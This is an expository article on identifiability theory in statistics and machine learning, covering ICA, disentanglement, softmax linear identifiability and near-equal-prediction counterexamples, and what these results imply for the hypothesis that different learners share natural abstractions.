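# What identifiability theory implies about whether different learners find the same abstractions

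## Latent variables, identifiability and the claim that learners share abstractions

A statistical model is identifiable if unlimited data would determine its hidden quantities, except for harmless differences such as a change of units. Econometricians were working on the idea by 1950, and over the last decade machine-learning researchers have used it to ask which internal features a neural network must learn, given its data.

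The natural abstractions hypothesis has a separate origin in a long series of online posts by John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want). Roughly, the hypothesis is that the world lends itself to certain high-level summaries, such as "tree" or "temperature", and that a wide range of learners, human and artificial, come to use much the same ones.

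If the data determine a model's hidden variables, two learners that fit the same data should arrive at the same hidden variables, and identifiability theorems would prove that they converge. Whether this argument works depends on the theorems' conditions and on what "the same" means in them.

### Observables, latents and equivalence classes

An *observable* is a quantity that a learner can measure, such as a pixel, a token (a word or piece of a word) or a label. A *latent variable* (also called a latent or factor) is an unobserved quantity in a model that helps to explain the observables. A *learner* is any system that fits a model to data, such as a neural network, a person or an idealised Bayesian agent, which updates its beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. In a neural network, the latents of interest usually make up the *representation*, the vector of activations that the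 network assigns to an input.

A learner's *model class* is the set of models it can choose from, together with the assumptions they all share, such as that the latents are independent or combine linearly. Its *data regime* is the data it gets, including which labels, environments or interventions vary in those data. Models in one class that fit the same data equally well form an *equivalence class*, and more data of the same kind will not narrow the choice among them.

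Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, illustrate this with a simulated coin. A computer draws a hidden number from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution and prints "heads" if the number is zero or more, "tails" otherwise. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio of the Gaussian's mean to its standard deviation. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives heads 69% of the time, and so does a mean of 3 with a standard deviation of 6. Even infinitely many tosses would therefore determine only the ratio, not the mean and standard deviation separately. But if the same tosses are described by a different model class, with the probability of heads as its only parameter, that parameter is identifiable from the long-run frequency of heads.

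The formal definition follows the coin closely. Write P_θ for the distribution over observables that a model with parameters θ produces. The model class is identifiable if P_θ = P_θ′ implies θ = θ′. Hardly any interesting model passes a test that strict, so researchers relax it: equal distributions over the observables must imply that the latents are equal *up to* a stated set of transformations H. If P_θ = P_θ′, then some h in H turns the latents of one model into the latents of the other, for every input. (When the model includes noise, an input no longer fixes the latents exactly, and the comparison is between the probabilities that each model assigns to them.)

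How closely the learners' latents must match then depends on how large H is. H usually has to include at least reorderings and changes of sign, because a set of images doesn't determine whether a model should number an object's position before its colour, or measure the position from left to right or from right to left. A much larger H contains every invertible linear map, so each latent of one learner may be a weighted sum of all the latents of the other. Results of this kind are called *linear identifiability*.

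### Agreeing with each other and agreeing with the world

Two learners can find the same latents without either recovering the factors that generated the data. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) separate these two properties in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*. *Statistical identifiability* means that repeated training of a model class gives the same latents, up to a stated class of transformations H. Formally, if f and f′ are the representation functions of any two parameter settings that minimise the expected loss on the data distribution, then some h in H satisfies ‖f − h∘f′‖ ≤ ε. This means that f and h∘f′ differ by at most ε on every input, except possibly on a set of inputs with probability zero. *Structural identifiability* means that the learned latents match the factors that generated the data. If u maps each input to its true factors, then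 for every minimiser's representation function f, some h in H must satisfy ‖h∘f − u‖ ≤ ε.

When the tolerance is zero, structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability, because if h turns f into u and h′ turns f′ into u, then applying h and then the inverse of h′ turns f into f′. With a nonzero tolerance, the argument still works as long as there is a limit to how much the transformations can stretch distances.

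The converse fails, and Nelson and colleagues show this with a regression in which the model is wrong. Suppose that y = x², but the learners can fit only straight lines. If x is spread evenly from 0 to 1, least squares gives every learner the line y = x − 1/6. They agree exactly on a slope of 1, although the true curve has no constant slope. If x is instead spread evenly from 0 to 2, they agree exactly on a slope of 2. The learners have still found something real, the straight line nearest to the true curve, but which line is nearest depends on the range of x in their data, even though the curve itself stays the same.

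The structural notion of identifiability comes from econometrics. In 1950 Koopmans and Reiersøl asked whether only one structure within a model could have generated a given distribution of observables. This presupposes that one of those structures did generate it, which, as Nelson and colleagues remark, is hard to reconcile with the statisticians' saying that all models are wrong.

### Two Gaussian factors and a rotation

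The standard example of a failure of identifiability needs only two latents. Let s₁ and s₂ be independent, each Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and let learner A explain two observables by

x₁ = 2s₁
x₂ = s₁ + s₂.

The variance of x₁ is then 4, the variance of x₂ is 2, and their covariance is 2. These three numbers completely determine a Gaussian distribution over x₁ and x₂ with mean zero.

Learner B turns the two factors by 45 degrees:

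t₁ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2
t₂ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2.

These are also independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, because the cloud of points (s₁, s₂) is perfectly round and looks the same from every angle. Rewriting the observables in terms of the new factors gives

x₁ = √2·t₁ + √2·t₂
x₂ = √2·t₂.

The variance of x₁ is 2 + 2 = 4, the variance of x₂ is 2, and the covariance is 2, as before. Since the two models produce the same distribution, no amount of data can distinguish them.

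The factors differ a good deal. At the data point x₁ = 2, x₂ = 2, learner A finds both factors present in equal strength (s₁ = 1, s₂ = 1), while learner B finds the first absent and the second strong (t₁ = 0, t₂ = 1.41). The two models also relate the observables in opposite ways. In A's model, x₁ comes from one factor, and x₂ is half of x₁ plus a contribution from the other factor. In B's model, x₂ comes from one factor, and x₁ has the added contribution. If A and B read their models causally, they would draw the arrow in opposite directions. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti note that the direction of effect between two Gaussian variables in a linear model is unidentifiable.

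The same holds for any rotation, not only 45 degrees. If A is the mixing matrix, the covariance of the observables is AAᵀ. Replacing A with ARᵀ, where R is any rotation, leaves the covariance unchanged, because (ARᵀ)(ARᵀ)ᵀ = ARᵀRAᵀ = AAᵀ. The mixing matrix has four entries and the covariance has only three distinct ones, so one angle remains free.

The trouble comes from the roundness of the Gaussian cloud, so other shapes avoid it. Suppose s₁ and s₂ are spread evenly between −1 and 1, so that the points fill a square. After a turn of 45 degrees, the square stands on its corner, and t₁ reaches its largest value, 1.41, only where s₁ = 1 and s₂ = −1. At that corner t₂ must be 0, so knowing t₁ gives information about t₂. The turned factors are therefore not independent, and a learner whose model class admits only independent factors must reject them. *Independent component analysis* (ICA), which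 searches for an unmixing that yields independent components, relies on this fact. When the mixing is linear and at most one factor is Gaussian, the factors are identifiable up to order, sign and scale. Darmois and Skitovich proved this in the 1950s, and Comon made it the foundation of ICA in 1994.

### When the mixing may be nonlinear

Real images are generally not weighted sums of their causes, so the natural next step is to let the observables be any smooth, invertible function of independent factors. The factors are then no longer identifiable, even if they are non-Gaussian. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that infinitely many solutions always exist if the mixing functions are unrestricted, and showed how to construct whole families of them. Their construction generalises one that Darmois published in 1952. It works as follows for two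 observables, such as the height and weight of people in some population.

1. Keep height as the first factor, just as it is.
2. For each person, compute the share of people *of the same height* who weigh less. In symbols, g(ξ₁, ξ₂) = P(x₂ < ξ₂ | x₁ = ξ₁). Take this percentile as the second factor.
3. Among people of any one height, the percentile spreads evenly from 0 to 1, as percentiles always do. Since this is true at every height, the percentile is independent of height.
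4. Height and percentile together give back the weight. So the data are an invertible mixture of two independent factors, as the model class requires.
5. Nothing in the argument depended on starting from height. Start from weight, or from any smooth combination of the two, and the same steps produce a partner that is independent of it.
6. Finally, stretch or squeeze the scale of each factor until its distribution has whatever shape the model class prescribes.

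Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables*, call it absurd that, if independence is the only criterion, any observed variable could count as an independent component. Assuming a shape for the factors' distributions does not help, because incorrect factors can have the same distributions as the true ones.

A learner with no restriction on the mixing function may find independent factors that differ from the ones that generated the data. Let s₁ and s₂ be independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let x₁ = s₁ and x₂ = s₁ + s₂. The mixing is linear and the factors are not Gaussian, so a learner restricted to linear mixing recovers s₁ and s₂. A learner without that restriction may instead find v₁, the percentile of x₂ among all data points, and v₂, the percentile of x₁ among points with the same x₂. Where x₂ is below 1, v₁ = x₂²/2 and v₂ = x₁/x₂.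 These factors are also independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Now take the point s = (0.2, 0.6), where the observables are (0.2, 0.8). The second learner's factors are v = (0.32, 0.25). Lower s₂ to 0.1 and leave s₁ alone, and v becomes (0.045, 0.67): one true factor has changed and both of the rival factors have moved. (The map from x to v has a kink at x₂ = 1, which comes from the sharp edges of the uniform distribution. Factors with smooth densities give smooth maps.)

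These results mattered to machine learning because many researchers were trying to learn, from unlabelled images, *disentangled* representations, in which each factor of variation in the data has its own coordinate. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that this is impossible without further assumptions. For any two or more independent factors with a density, there are infinitely many one-to-one maps that preserve the distribution of the factors while making every new factor depend on every old one. The proof reuses the rotation. The map converts each factor to its percentile and then to a Gaussian value, rotates the Gaussian values by a matrix with no zero entries, and reverses the two conversions. With a 45-degree rotation, the uniform factors (0.2, 0.6) become roughly (0.22, 0.34).

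They then ran experiments with six methods, all variants of the variational autoencoder (a network that compresses each input into a few latents and rebuilds the input from them). They trained each method at six strengths of regularisation on seven image data sets with 50 random seeds, more than 12,000 models in all. Six metrics scored how well each model had separated the true factors. The choice of method explained on average 37% of the variance in these scores. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. If retraining always gave the same latents up to order, sign and scale, the seed would have mattered little. They also found no way to pick out the good runs without labels. Settings that had done best on one data set and metric matched or beat a randomly chosen model 80.7% of the time on the same data set and metric, but only 59.3%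 of the time when moved to a random data set. The images were mostly simple shapes and toys, and the study fixed its six regularisation strengths in advance, so some method may have had a better setting that they didn't try.

Since 2018, researchers have found many ways to restore identifiability, all of which add something to the data or restrict the model class. Suppose the data come in known segments, such as recordings from different people, and the distributions of the factors change between segments while the mixing stays fixed. A false set of factors then has to be independent in every segment, and with enough varied segments the true factors can be recovered up to a separate distortion of each one's scale. Labels can also restore identifiability. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) proved that in supervised learning the best encoders are linear in the true latents if the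 representation has at least as many dimensions as there are latents, and that identifiability generally fails if it has fewer.

Restricting the mixing function also helps, but too strong a restriction can rule out nonlinear mixing. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti show that if a smooth mixing function preserves lengths and angles around every point, and there are as many observables as factors, it can only be a rotation or reflection plus a shift.

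### The Universality Hypothesis

The natural abstractions hypothesis bundles several claims, and Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, took it apart. They separate the *Universality Hypothesis*, that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions, from a proposal about the mathematics of those abstractions, which they call the Redundant Information Hypothesis. An abstraction, in their usage, is a summary of a complicated system that throws away most of the detail and keeps what matters for certain predictions. Universality then has four subclaims:

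- 1a. Most cognitive systems learn subsets of the same abstractions. Out of everything there is to know about a system, a fairly small body of information covers what nearly all of them track.
- 1b. The space of abstractions in use is roughly discrete.
- 1c. Most general cognitive systems can learn the same abstractions. Someone who has never seen snow lacks the concept, but picks it up from a few examples when snow arrives.
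- 1d. Humans and machine-learning models both belong to the class of systems that use these natural abstractions.

The informal argument that learners share abstractions is that they face similar prediction problems. A mouse running from a cat doesn't need to track the movement of each hair on the cat, because noise swamps any effect those hairs could have on the mouse. The cat's position and direction do matter to the mouse, and would matter to almost any other creature in the room.

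Chan, Lang and Jenner illustrate subclaim 1b with a rotating gear. One system might track the gear's rotational speed and temperature, while another might track only a weighted sum, a × speed + b × temperature. The weights a and b can vary smoothly, so there is a continuous family of such sums, each of which keeps slightly different information. Subclaim 1b is that cognitive systems use speed and temperature rather than various mixtures of the two.

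In identifiability terms, this is a claim about a small equivalence class. Two learners could both predict everything about the gear correctly, one with the latents speed and temperature and the other with speed + temperature and speed − temperature. Each can compute the other's latents, so their predictions can't distinguish them, and they are equivalent under a theorem that establishes agreement only up to invertible linear maps. Subclaim 1b rules out the second learner. A theorem supporting it would have to reduce the ambiguity to something like reordering and rescaling, as linear ICA does for non-Gaussian factors.

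Chan, Lang and Jenner's own example is a little different, because a learner that keeps only one weighted sum cannot recover the gear's speed from it. Such a learner would make worse predictions about anything that depends on speed by itself, so requiring equal predictions can rule it out even where that requirement does not rule out the pair of mixtures.

They add that nobody should expect abstractions to be perfectly discrete. Learners with different values and environments may settle on slightly different versions of an abstraction, and they claim only that this variation is too small for one abstraction to blend into the next. Nelson and colleagues' definition covers both parts of "roughly discrete", with the set H containing the transformations that do not matter and the tolerance ε allowing for the remaining variation.

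### Four premises between a theorem and convergence

Getting from an identifiability theorem to the conclusion that two learners share abstractions takes four premises:

- the learners share a model class;
- their predictions match;
- the equivalence class is small enough for its members to count as the same concept;
- for the further conclusion that the learners have found real factors, the world fits the model class.

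Suppose learner A ends up with parameters θ and learner B with θ′. Because they share a model class, θ and θ′ are both in Θ, the set the theorem covers. Their predictions match, so P_θ = P_θ′, and the theorem then gives an h in H that turns A's latents into B's. Because the equivalence class is small, applying h does not change the concept. So far, the argument does not require the process that generated the data to be in Θ. If that process is also in Θ, with parameters θ*, and A's predictions match the data, the same step links A's latents to the true factors.

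It is a strong assumption that a person and a neural network share a model class. In the example with uniform factors, where the learners don't share one, the linear learner and the unrestricted learner both fit the data perfectly but can still represent the same point as (0.2, 0.6) and (0.32, 0.25). Subclaim 1d is about humans and machine-learning models, and Wentworth's working hypothesis concerns distributed systems produced by local selection pressures, which would include both brains and trained networks. That is far wider than the model class of any theorem above. A defender of universality could reply that evolution and training impose similar restrictions in effect. That may be true, but it is an empirical claim about brains and networks.

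Two learners have matched predictions when their distributions over the observables are equal, in the same data regime and at the exact optimum. Trained networks only approximate this, and nearly equal predictions do not guarantee nearly equal representations. Learners that match on the inputs they have both seen may also differ on others, like the regression learners that saw different ranges of x. Subclaim 1c reduces this difficulty because it concerns what a system *can* learn once it encounters the right data, whereas the theorems compare learners that already have those data.

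Mathematics alone does not determine how small an equivalence class has to be, and much depends on the purpose. Celsius and Fahrenheit belong to a continuous family of temperature scales that differ by a rescaling and a shift, and people regard them as one concept. A linear map of speed and temperature can also replace speed with speed + temperature, but hardly anyone would call those one concept. A researcher who has labelled examples of speed can fit a linear readout to either gear model and recover speed equally well, so the whole linear class is harmless for that purpose. Someone who inspects a single coordinate hoping to find a concept will be misled by one model but not the other.

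The requirement that the world fit the model class is the hardest to check, because an identifiability theorem is a conditional statement about a set of models. Its proof compares these models with each other and uses no facts about the world, so the theorem would be true even if its assumptions held nowhere. Locatello and colleagues make the related point that assumptions, or inductive biases, are necessary both in the models, so that training arrives at a specific set of solutions, and in the data sets, so that those solutions match the process that generated the data.

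Data can sometimes show that a model class is wrong. If no linear unmixing of the observables gives independent components, the linear ICA model is false. Data can't rule out the unrestricted nonlinear model this way, because Darmois's construction finds independent components for any data. So the restrictions that make a model identifiable also make it possible to refute.

Passing the test does not prove that the restrictions hold, though. In the example with uniform factors, the same observables could arise in two ways. In the first case, the real causes are s₁ and s₂, and the observables are x₁ = s₁ and x₂ = s₁ + s₂. In the second, the real causes are v₁ and v₂, and a nonlinear function of them yields the same observables. A learner restricted to linear mixing gets identical data in both cases, so it finds perfectly independent components and reports s₁ and s₂ in both. Its answer is wrong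 in the second case because the theorem that guarantees it, though still true, assumes linear mixing.

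## Classifiers and language models that make identical predictions

Most image classifiers and language models end with the same small piece of arithmetic. The network first turns its input x, such as a photograph or the text so far, into a list of M numbers, the *embedding* f(x). It also has a list of M numbers for each possible answer y, such as a class label or the next token. This second list, g(y), is the *output embedding* of that answer. To score an answer, the network multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives the inner product f(x)·g(y). The *softmax* function then exponentiates the scores and divides each by the total, so that they become probabilities:

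p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)), where the sum runs over all possible answers y′.

*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves that if two models of this form give every answer the same probability for every input, and the answers are varied enough, their embeddings are related by an invertible linear map. The theorem does not assume that true factors generated the data, so it concerns statistical rather than structural identifiability.

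### Systems that fit the form

In an ordinary classifier, f is the whole network up to its last layer, and g(y) is the set of last-layer weights for class y. OpenAI's early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 have the same form, where g(y) is token y's output embedding, stored in a lookup table. So does BERT, a Google model trained to fill in blanked-out words. Many networks also add a constant, called a bias, to each answer's score. These networks have the same form too, because appending a 1 to every f(x) and the bias for y to g(y) gives the same score.

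Some contrastive learners also belong to the family. They train without human labels by picking the right match for an input from a set that also contains distractors. In contrastive predictive coding, the input may be one part of an image, and the possible answers may be patches from elsewhere in that image and from other images. Here g is a network that turns a patch into M numbers. Word2Vec, an early method for learning word vectors, falls outside the family because it applies an additional nonlinear function to the score.

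The form puts no limit on how a network computes f(x). Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) point out in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* that the two models need the same number of answers and the same M, but can have different architectures and any number of hidden layers. A convolutional network and a transformer can therefore belong to the same model class, which constrains a network's internals much less than linear mixing would.

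### From equal probabilities to a linear map

Suppose that the models (f, g) and (f′, g′) give identical probabilities. The proof then takes five steps.

1. Choose one answer, y₀, as the *pivot*. For any other answer y, take the logarithm of p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x). Both probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels and leaves f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)). Write g₀(y) for the difference g(y) − g(y₀).
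2. The other model has the same probabilities and therefore the same log ratio, so f(x)·g₀(y) = f′(x)·g₀′(y).
3. Do this for M different answers, and make the M vectors g₀(y) the columns of a square matrix L. Build L′ from the other model in the same way. The M equations then become a single one, Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x).
4. If L has an inverse, multiply both sides by the inverse of Lᵀ. The result is f(x) = A f′(x), with A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ. Only output embeddings go into A, so the same matrix works for every input.
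5. A must also have an inverse. Suppose that the embeddings f(x), taken over all inputs, span all M dimensions. Then the vectors Lᵀf(x) span them too. But these are the same vectors as L′ᵀf′(x), which could not span M dimensions if L′ᵀ flattened any direction. So L′ᵀ has an inverse, and so does A.

The converse is also true. Multiplying every embedding by any invertible matrix, and every output embedding by the inverse of that matrix's transpose, leaves every probability unchanged because the two changes cancel in the inner product. In their 2026 paper, Nielsen and colleagues therefore state the theorem in both directions, so that two models make equal predictions exactly when such a matrix connects them.

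### Three labels in two dimensions

Let M be 2 and the labels be cat, dog and car. Model 1 has the output embeddings (1, 0) for cat, (0, 1) for dog and (0, 0) for car. Model 2 has (4, 1) for cat, (4, 2) for dog and (3, 1) for car. With car as the pivot, the differences for cat and dog are (1, 0) and (0, 1) in model 1, and (1, 0) and (1, 1) in model 2.

Now suppose both models give an image P a 60% chance of being a cat, 30% a dog and 10% a car. The log ratios against car are ln 6 = 1.79 for cat and ln 3 = 1.10 for dog. In model 1 the embedding must therefore be (1.79, 1.10). In model 2 the first coordinate must be 1.79 and the two coordinates must add up to 1.10, so the embedding is (1.79, −0.69). The same calculation for two more images gives:

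| Image | Cat, dog, car | Embedding in model 1 | Embedding in model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60%, 30%, 10% | (1.79, 1.10) | (1.79, −0.69) |
| Q | 30%, 60%, 10% | (1.10, 1.79) | (1.10, 0.69) |
| R | 50%, 25%, 25% | (0.69, 0) | (0.69, −0.69) |

In every row, the two models have the same first coordinate, and model 1's second coordinate is the sum of model 2's two coordinates. The matrix A therefore has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1).

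The second coordinate compares dog with car in model 1 and dog with cat in model 2. The image nearest to P is Q in model 1, at a distance of 0.98, with R 1.55 away. In model 2 the nearest is R, at 1.10, with Q 1.55 away. A researcher who used nearest neighbours to find out which images a model treats as alike would therefore get opposite answers from the two models, even though they assign identical probabilities. The angle between the cat and dog difference vectors is 90 degrees in model 1 and 45 degrees in model 2.

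### The diversity condition

Steps 4 and 5 assume the *diversity condition*. The differences between output embeddings must span all M dimensions, and so must the input embeddings. The differences can do this only if there are at least M + 1 answers, one for the pivot and M to compare with it.

The smallest version of GPT-2 has embeddings of 768 numbers, so it needs 769 tokens whose difference vectors are linearly independent. Its vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, and Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) conclude in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that GPT-2 easily satisfies the condition.

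A large vocabulary doesn't guarantee diversity, since 50,000 vectors could all lie in one plane. Roeder and colleagues argue that such an exact coincidence has probability zero because networks start from random weights. Nelson and colleagues think diversity is best treated as a condition on the model, because nearly any data set with enough distinct answers allows a model to satisfy it.

Image classifiers, though, often have too few classes for their predictions to determine their embeddings. The standard version of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, has 2,048 units in its last hidden layer and distinguishes 1,000 classes. The differences between its output embeddings span at most 999 dimensions, so at least 1,049 dimensions of the last hidden layer have no effect on its predictions. Two such networks could make identical predictions and differ in any way in those dimensions.

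### What Roeder, Metz and Kingma measured

Training never produces exactly equal predictions, so Roeder and colleagues also measured how close trained networks come to a linear match. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear combinations of two representations that correlate best with each other. The mean correlation is 1 if the representations are invertible linear functions of each other, and 0 if they are uncorrelated. The measure is therefore not affected by the differences that the theorem allows.

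They designed their first experiment to meet every assumption. They drew points from a two-dimensional Gaussian, assigned them radially to 18 classes, and trained a small network to classify them. To ensure that a member of the model class had generated the labels, they used this network's predictions as the labels for training two new networks with the same architecture but different random initializations. After about 4,000 training steps, a linear map aligned the new networks' two-dimensional representations, apart from small errors left by training.

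The second experiment used contrastive predictive coding on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Given a patch from the top half of a picture, each network had to pick out the matching patch from the bottom half, using 64-dimensional embeddings. The linear similarity between independently trained networks rose with longer training, more training data, and wider hidden layers, which ranged from 64 to 8,192 units.

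For the third, they ran about 2,000 sentences through the four published sizes of GPT-2 and compared the models at the last hidden layer and at three earlier layers. Across pairs of models, the last layers were much more alike than the earlier ones, as one would expect from the theorem.

The GPT-2 result is suggestive, but the theorem doesn't strictly cover it. The four models have different widths, while the proof assumes a single M, and the larger models predict better, so the models' predictions aren't identical. A looser version of the theorem may explain the similarity, or the models may resemble each other partly because they trained on the same text.

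### Spare dimensions and unequal widths

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to next-token predictors that differ in width or fail the diversity condition. In a small example without diversity, three tokens have the output embeddings (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). Subtracting the first from the other two leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which lie on one line. The first coordinate of the context embedding therefore adds the same amount to all three scores and cancels in the softmax. A second model can keep the second coordinate and add a cosine wave to the first without changing any predictions, yet no linear map turns one model's context embeddings into the other's.

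Their theorem sets such idle directions aside by dropping the part of the embeddings that has no effect on any inner product with a difference of output embeddings, and the part of those differences that has no effect on any inner product with an embedding. The two remaining parts always have the same number of dimensions, which Marconato and colleagues call the *effective complexity* of the model. In the three-token example it is 1. Two next-token predictors of any widths make the same predictions if and only if their effective complexities are equal and a matched pair of invertible linear maps connects their remaining parts. So if a 768-dimensional model and a wider one made identical predictions, the wider one would be using at most 768 dimensions to make them. Zhou and Klindt find the same freedom in supervised learning, where the loss does not constrain dimensions beyond those the labels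 require.

An "all or none" property is one that either every model with the same predictions has, or none has. Suppose a model reads a text followed by the question "Is this text in English?" and answers yes or no. In some models, a linear function of the embedding of the text alone gives the odds that the model will answer yes. If one model has this property, so does every model with the same predictions, provided that the property depends only on the parts of the embedding that affect predictions.

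The same goes for a well-known pattern in word vectors, where the difference between the output embeddings of "easy" and "easiest" may be parallel to the difference between those of "lucky" and "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues show that, once the idle directions are removed, the two differences are parallel exactly when the log ratio of one pair's probabilities is a fixed multiple of the other pair's log ratio in every context. This condition depends only on predictions, so models with equal predictions must share the pattern. It doesn't depend on what the words mean, so random strings of letters could show the same pattern.

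Researchers often see parallel lines when they plot embeddings along the directions of greatest variance, but this doesn't follow from Marconato and colleagues' theorem. The theorem allows huge distortions in idle directions, which would dominate such plots. Since the lines are visible, the distortions must be small in practice. Marconato and colleagues suggest two explanations: the widths that people choose may happen to satisfy diversity, or the architecture and training algorithm may favour a subset of the equivalent models. The second explanation would support the Universality Hypothesis, since learners would then agree more closely than their predictions require.

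### One shared linear space

If two learners have the same possible answers, satisfy the diversity condition and make identical predictions, their last-layer representations are linear transformations of each other, regardless of architecture or random initialization. Linear readouts can therefore recover the same concepts from either model.

The proof also makes the result somewhat less surprising. The product Lᵀf(x) is a list of M log ratios between the model's own output probabilities, so under diversity the embedding is that list in different coordinates. In the smallest GPT-2, the probabilities of 769 suitable tokens determine the embedding, and so also the probabilities of all the other tokens. The match between two learners' last layers is therefore a restatement of the match between their predictions.

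How much two models with identical predictions must share in their representations depends on the set of possible answers. Two classifiers whose only labels are cat, dog and car need not both represent a dog's breed, except where the breed changes the probabilities of those labels. A next-token predictor has far more possible answers and predicts them in very varied contexts, so the guarantee covers much more of what it represents.

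Newer language models also need shared answers. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) describes experiments that fitted linear maps, plus a constant shift, between the final hidden states of independently trained models. The maps preserved performance on classification and sometimes on text generation, but success depended on whether the models had compatible tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Marconato and colleagues prove their result only for a shared vocabulary, and conjecture that something similar holds for the tokens two vocabularies have in common.

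Two very good language models need not make identical predictions, because neither can match the true distribution of text exactly. A softmax gives every possible string a probability above zero, but Marconato and colleagues point out that many strings have a true probability of zero. Nielsen and colleagues proved in their 2025 paper that nearly identical predictions don't guarantee that models learn the same abstractions.

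Even when models make identical predictions, the theorem leaves the axes, lengths and angles of their embeddings undetermined, so it doesn't support subclaim 1b, that the abstractions in use are roughly discrete. Researchers who want individual axes need something more, such as sparse autoencoders, which split an embedding into many separate features.

The theorem also applies only to the last layer, because that is the only layer where an inner product with the output embeddings gives the score. Nielsen and colleagues described the identifiability of intermediate layers as an open problem in 2025. In the experiments of *Ventriloquist LLMs*, the linear match appeared only in the final one or two layers, and the paper treats it as a fact about the output space, not as evidence that the models reason alike.

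People also classify things and predict words, but they probably fall outside the family of models the theorem covers. It would apply to them only if they chose words according to a softmax over inner products, with the same vocabulary as the model's, and the proof gives no reason to think they do. Subclaim 1d, which puts humans and machine-learning models in one class, therefore needs other support.

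## Classifiers that make nearly identical predictions

The theorem about invertible linear maps doesn't strictly apply to trained networks, because they practically never make exactly equal predictions. *Challenges in Explaining Representational Similarity Through Identifiability* (Nielsen, Gresele and Dittadi, 2024) describes this as one of two obstacles to explaining the resemblance between networks through identifiability. The other is that two models can both have a nearly optimal loss and still have very different representations. Nielsen and colleagues proved this second observation as a theorem in 2025. They found that whether nearly equal predictions give nearly equal representations depends on how one measures closeness.

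The usual measure is the KL divergence. For a single input x it is

Σ p(y | x) · ln[p(y | x) / p′(y | x)],

where the sum runs over all answers y. The divergence between two models is the average of this quantity over the inputs, and it is zero only if their predictions are equal. It also measures how far a network is from the best possible fit. A classifier's usual loss, the *cross-entropy*, is the average of −ln p(correct answer). If model p generated the labels, the expected loss of any other model p′ exceeds p's own by exactly the KL divergence.

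### Swapping two labels

Nielsen and colleagues construct pairs of models whose predictions can be made as close as we like while their embeddings stay far apart. An example with two dimensions and four labels shows how. In model 1, the output embeddings of cat, dog, car and ship are arrows of the same length ρ, pointing east, north, west and south. Each photo's embedding is an arrow of length 1 that points less than 45 degrees from its correct label's arrow. A label's score for a photo is ρ times the cosine of the angle between their arrows, so every photo gets its highest score for the correct label.

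Model 2 comes from model 1 by the first two of these steps, and the third changes both models:

1. Permute the output embeddings. Ship now points west and car points south, while cat and dog stay where they were.
2. Move the photos with their labels. Every car photo makes a quarter turn anticlockwise and every ship photo a quarter turn clockwise, so each keeps its angle to its own label.
3. Lengthen the output embeddings of both models by increasing ρ, and leave the photos' embeddings alone.

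Model 1 places a car photo 20 degrees north of west, which is 20 degrees from car, 70 from dog, 110 from ship and 160 from cat. In model 2 the photo is still 20 degrees from car, but it is 70 from ship and 160 from dog. With ρ = 3, both models give car a probability of 84%, but model 1 gives dog 14%, while model 2 gives dog 0.3% and ship 14%. The KL divergence for this photo is 0.50. With ρ = 15, both models give car 99.99%, and the divergence falls to 0.0025.

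Meanwhile, the models' disagreement about dog grows with ρ. At ρ = 15, model 1 assigns dog a probability of about 1 in 7,800, and model 2 assigns it less than 1 in a trillion. The logarithm of the ratio between these probabilities is 1.28ρ. But the KL sum multiplies this logarithm by model 1's probability for dog, which shrinks roughly as e^(−0.6ρ). This exponential decay outweighs the linear growth of the logarithm, so the divergence goes to zero.

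No linear map turns one model's embeddings into the other's. In two dimensions, a linear map is determined by what it does to two arrows in different directions. The cat and dog photos are in the same places in both models, so the map would have to leave everything in place, but the car and ship photos have swapped places. Nielsen and colleagues prove the stronger result that no continuous map works either. Dog photos and car photos can be arbitrarily close together in model 1, on the two sides of the north-west line, but 90 degrees apart in model 2.

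Their theorem holds for any number of dimensions M that is two or more, provided there are at least M + 1 answers. For every positive ε, some pair of models has a KL divergence below ε but embeddings that no linear map connects. They also measured such pairs, spreading the labels evenly around a circle and then permuting them. The last column gives the mean canonical correlation, which would be 1 for a perfect linear match.

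| Length ρ of output embeddings | KL divergence | Correlation between embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 |
| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The proof allows the embedding to be any function of the input, but a neural network with ordinary activation functions can only compute a continuous one. If photos varied smoothly from dog to car, and neither model gave two different photos the same embedding, at least one model's embedding would have to jump at the boundary between the classes, so that model couldn't be such a network. If the classes form separate clusters with gaps between them, no jump is necessary.

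As a corollary, if each input has only one correct label, both models in such a pair can have a cross-entropy loss as close to zero as one likes. Training also pushes networks toward zero loss, because once a network ranks the correct answer first on every training input, multiplying all its output embeddings by a number above 1 lowers the loss further. The loss never reaches zero, since a softmax gives every answer some probability. So on such data there are no two perfect models to which the exact theorem could apply, and models can keep improving without coming to resemble each other.

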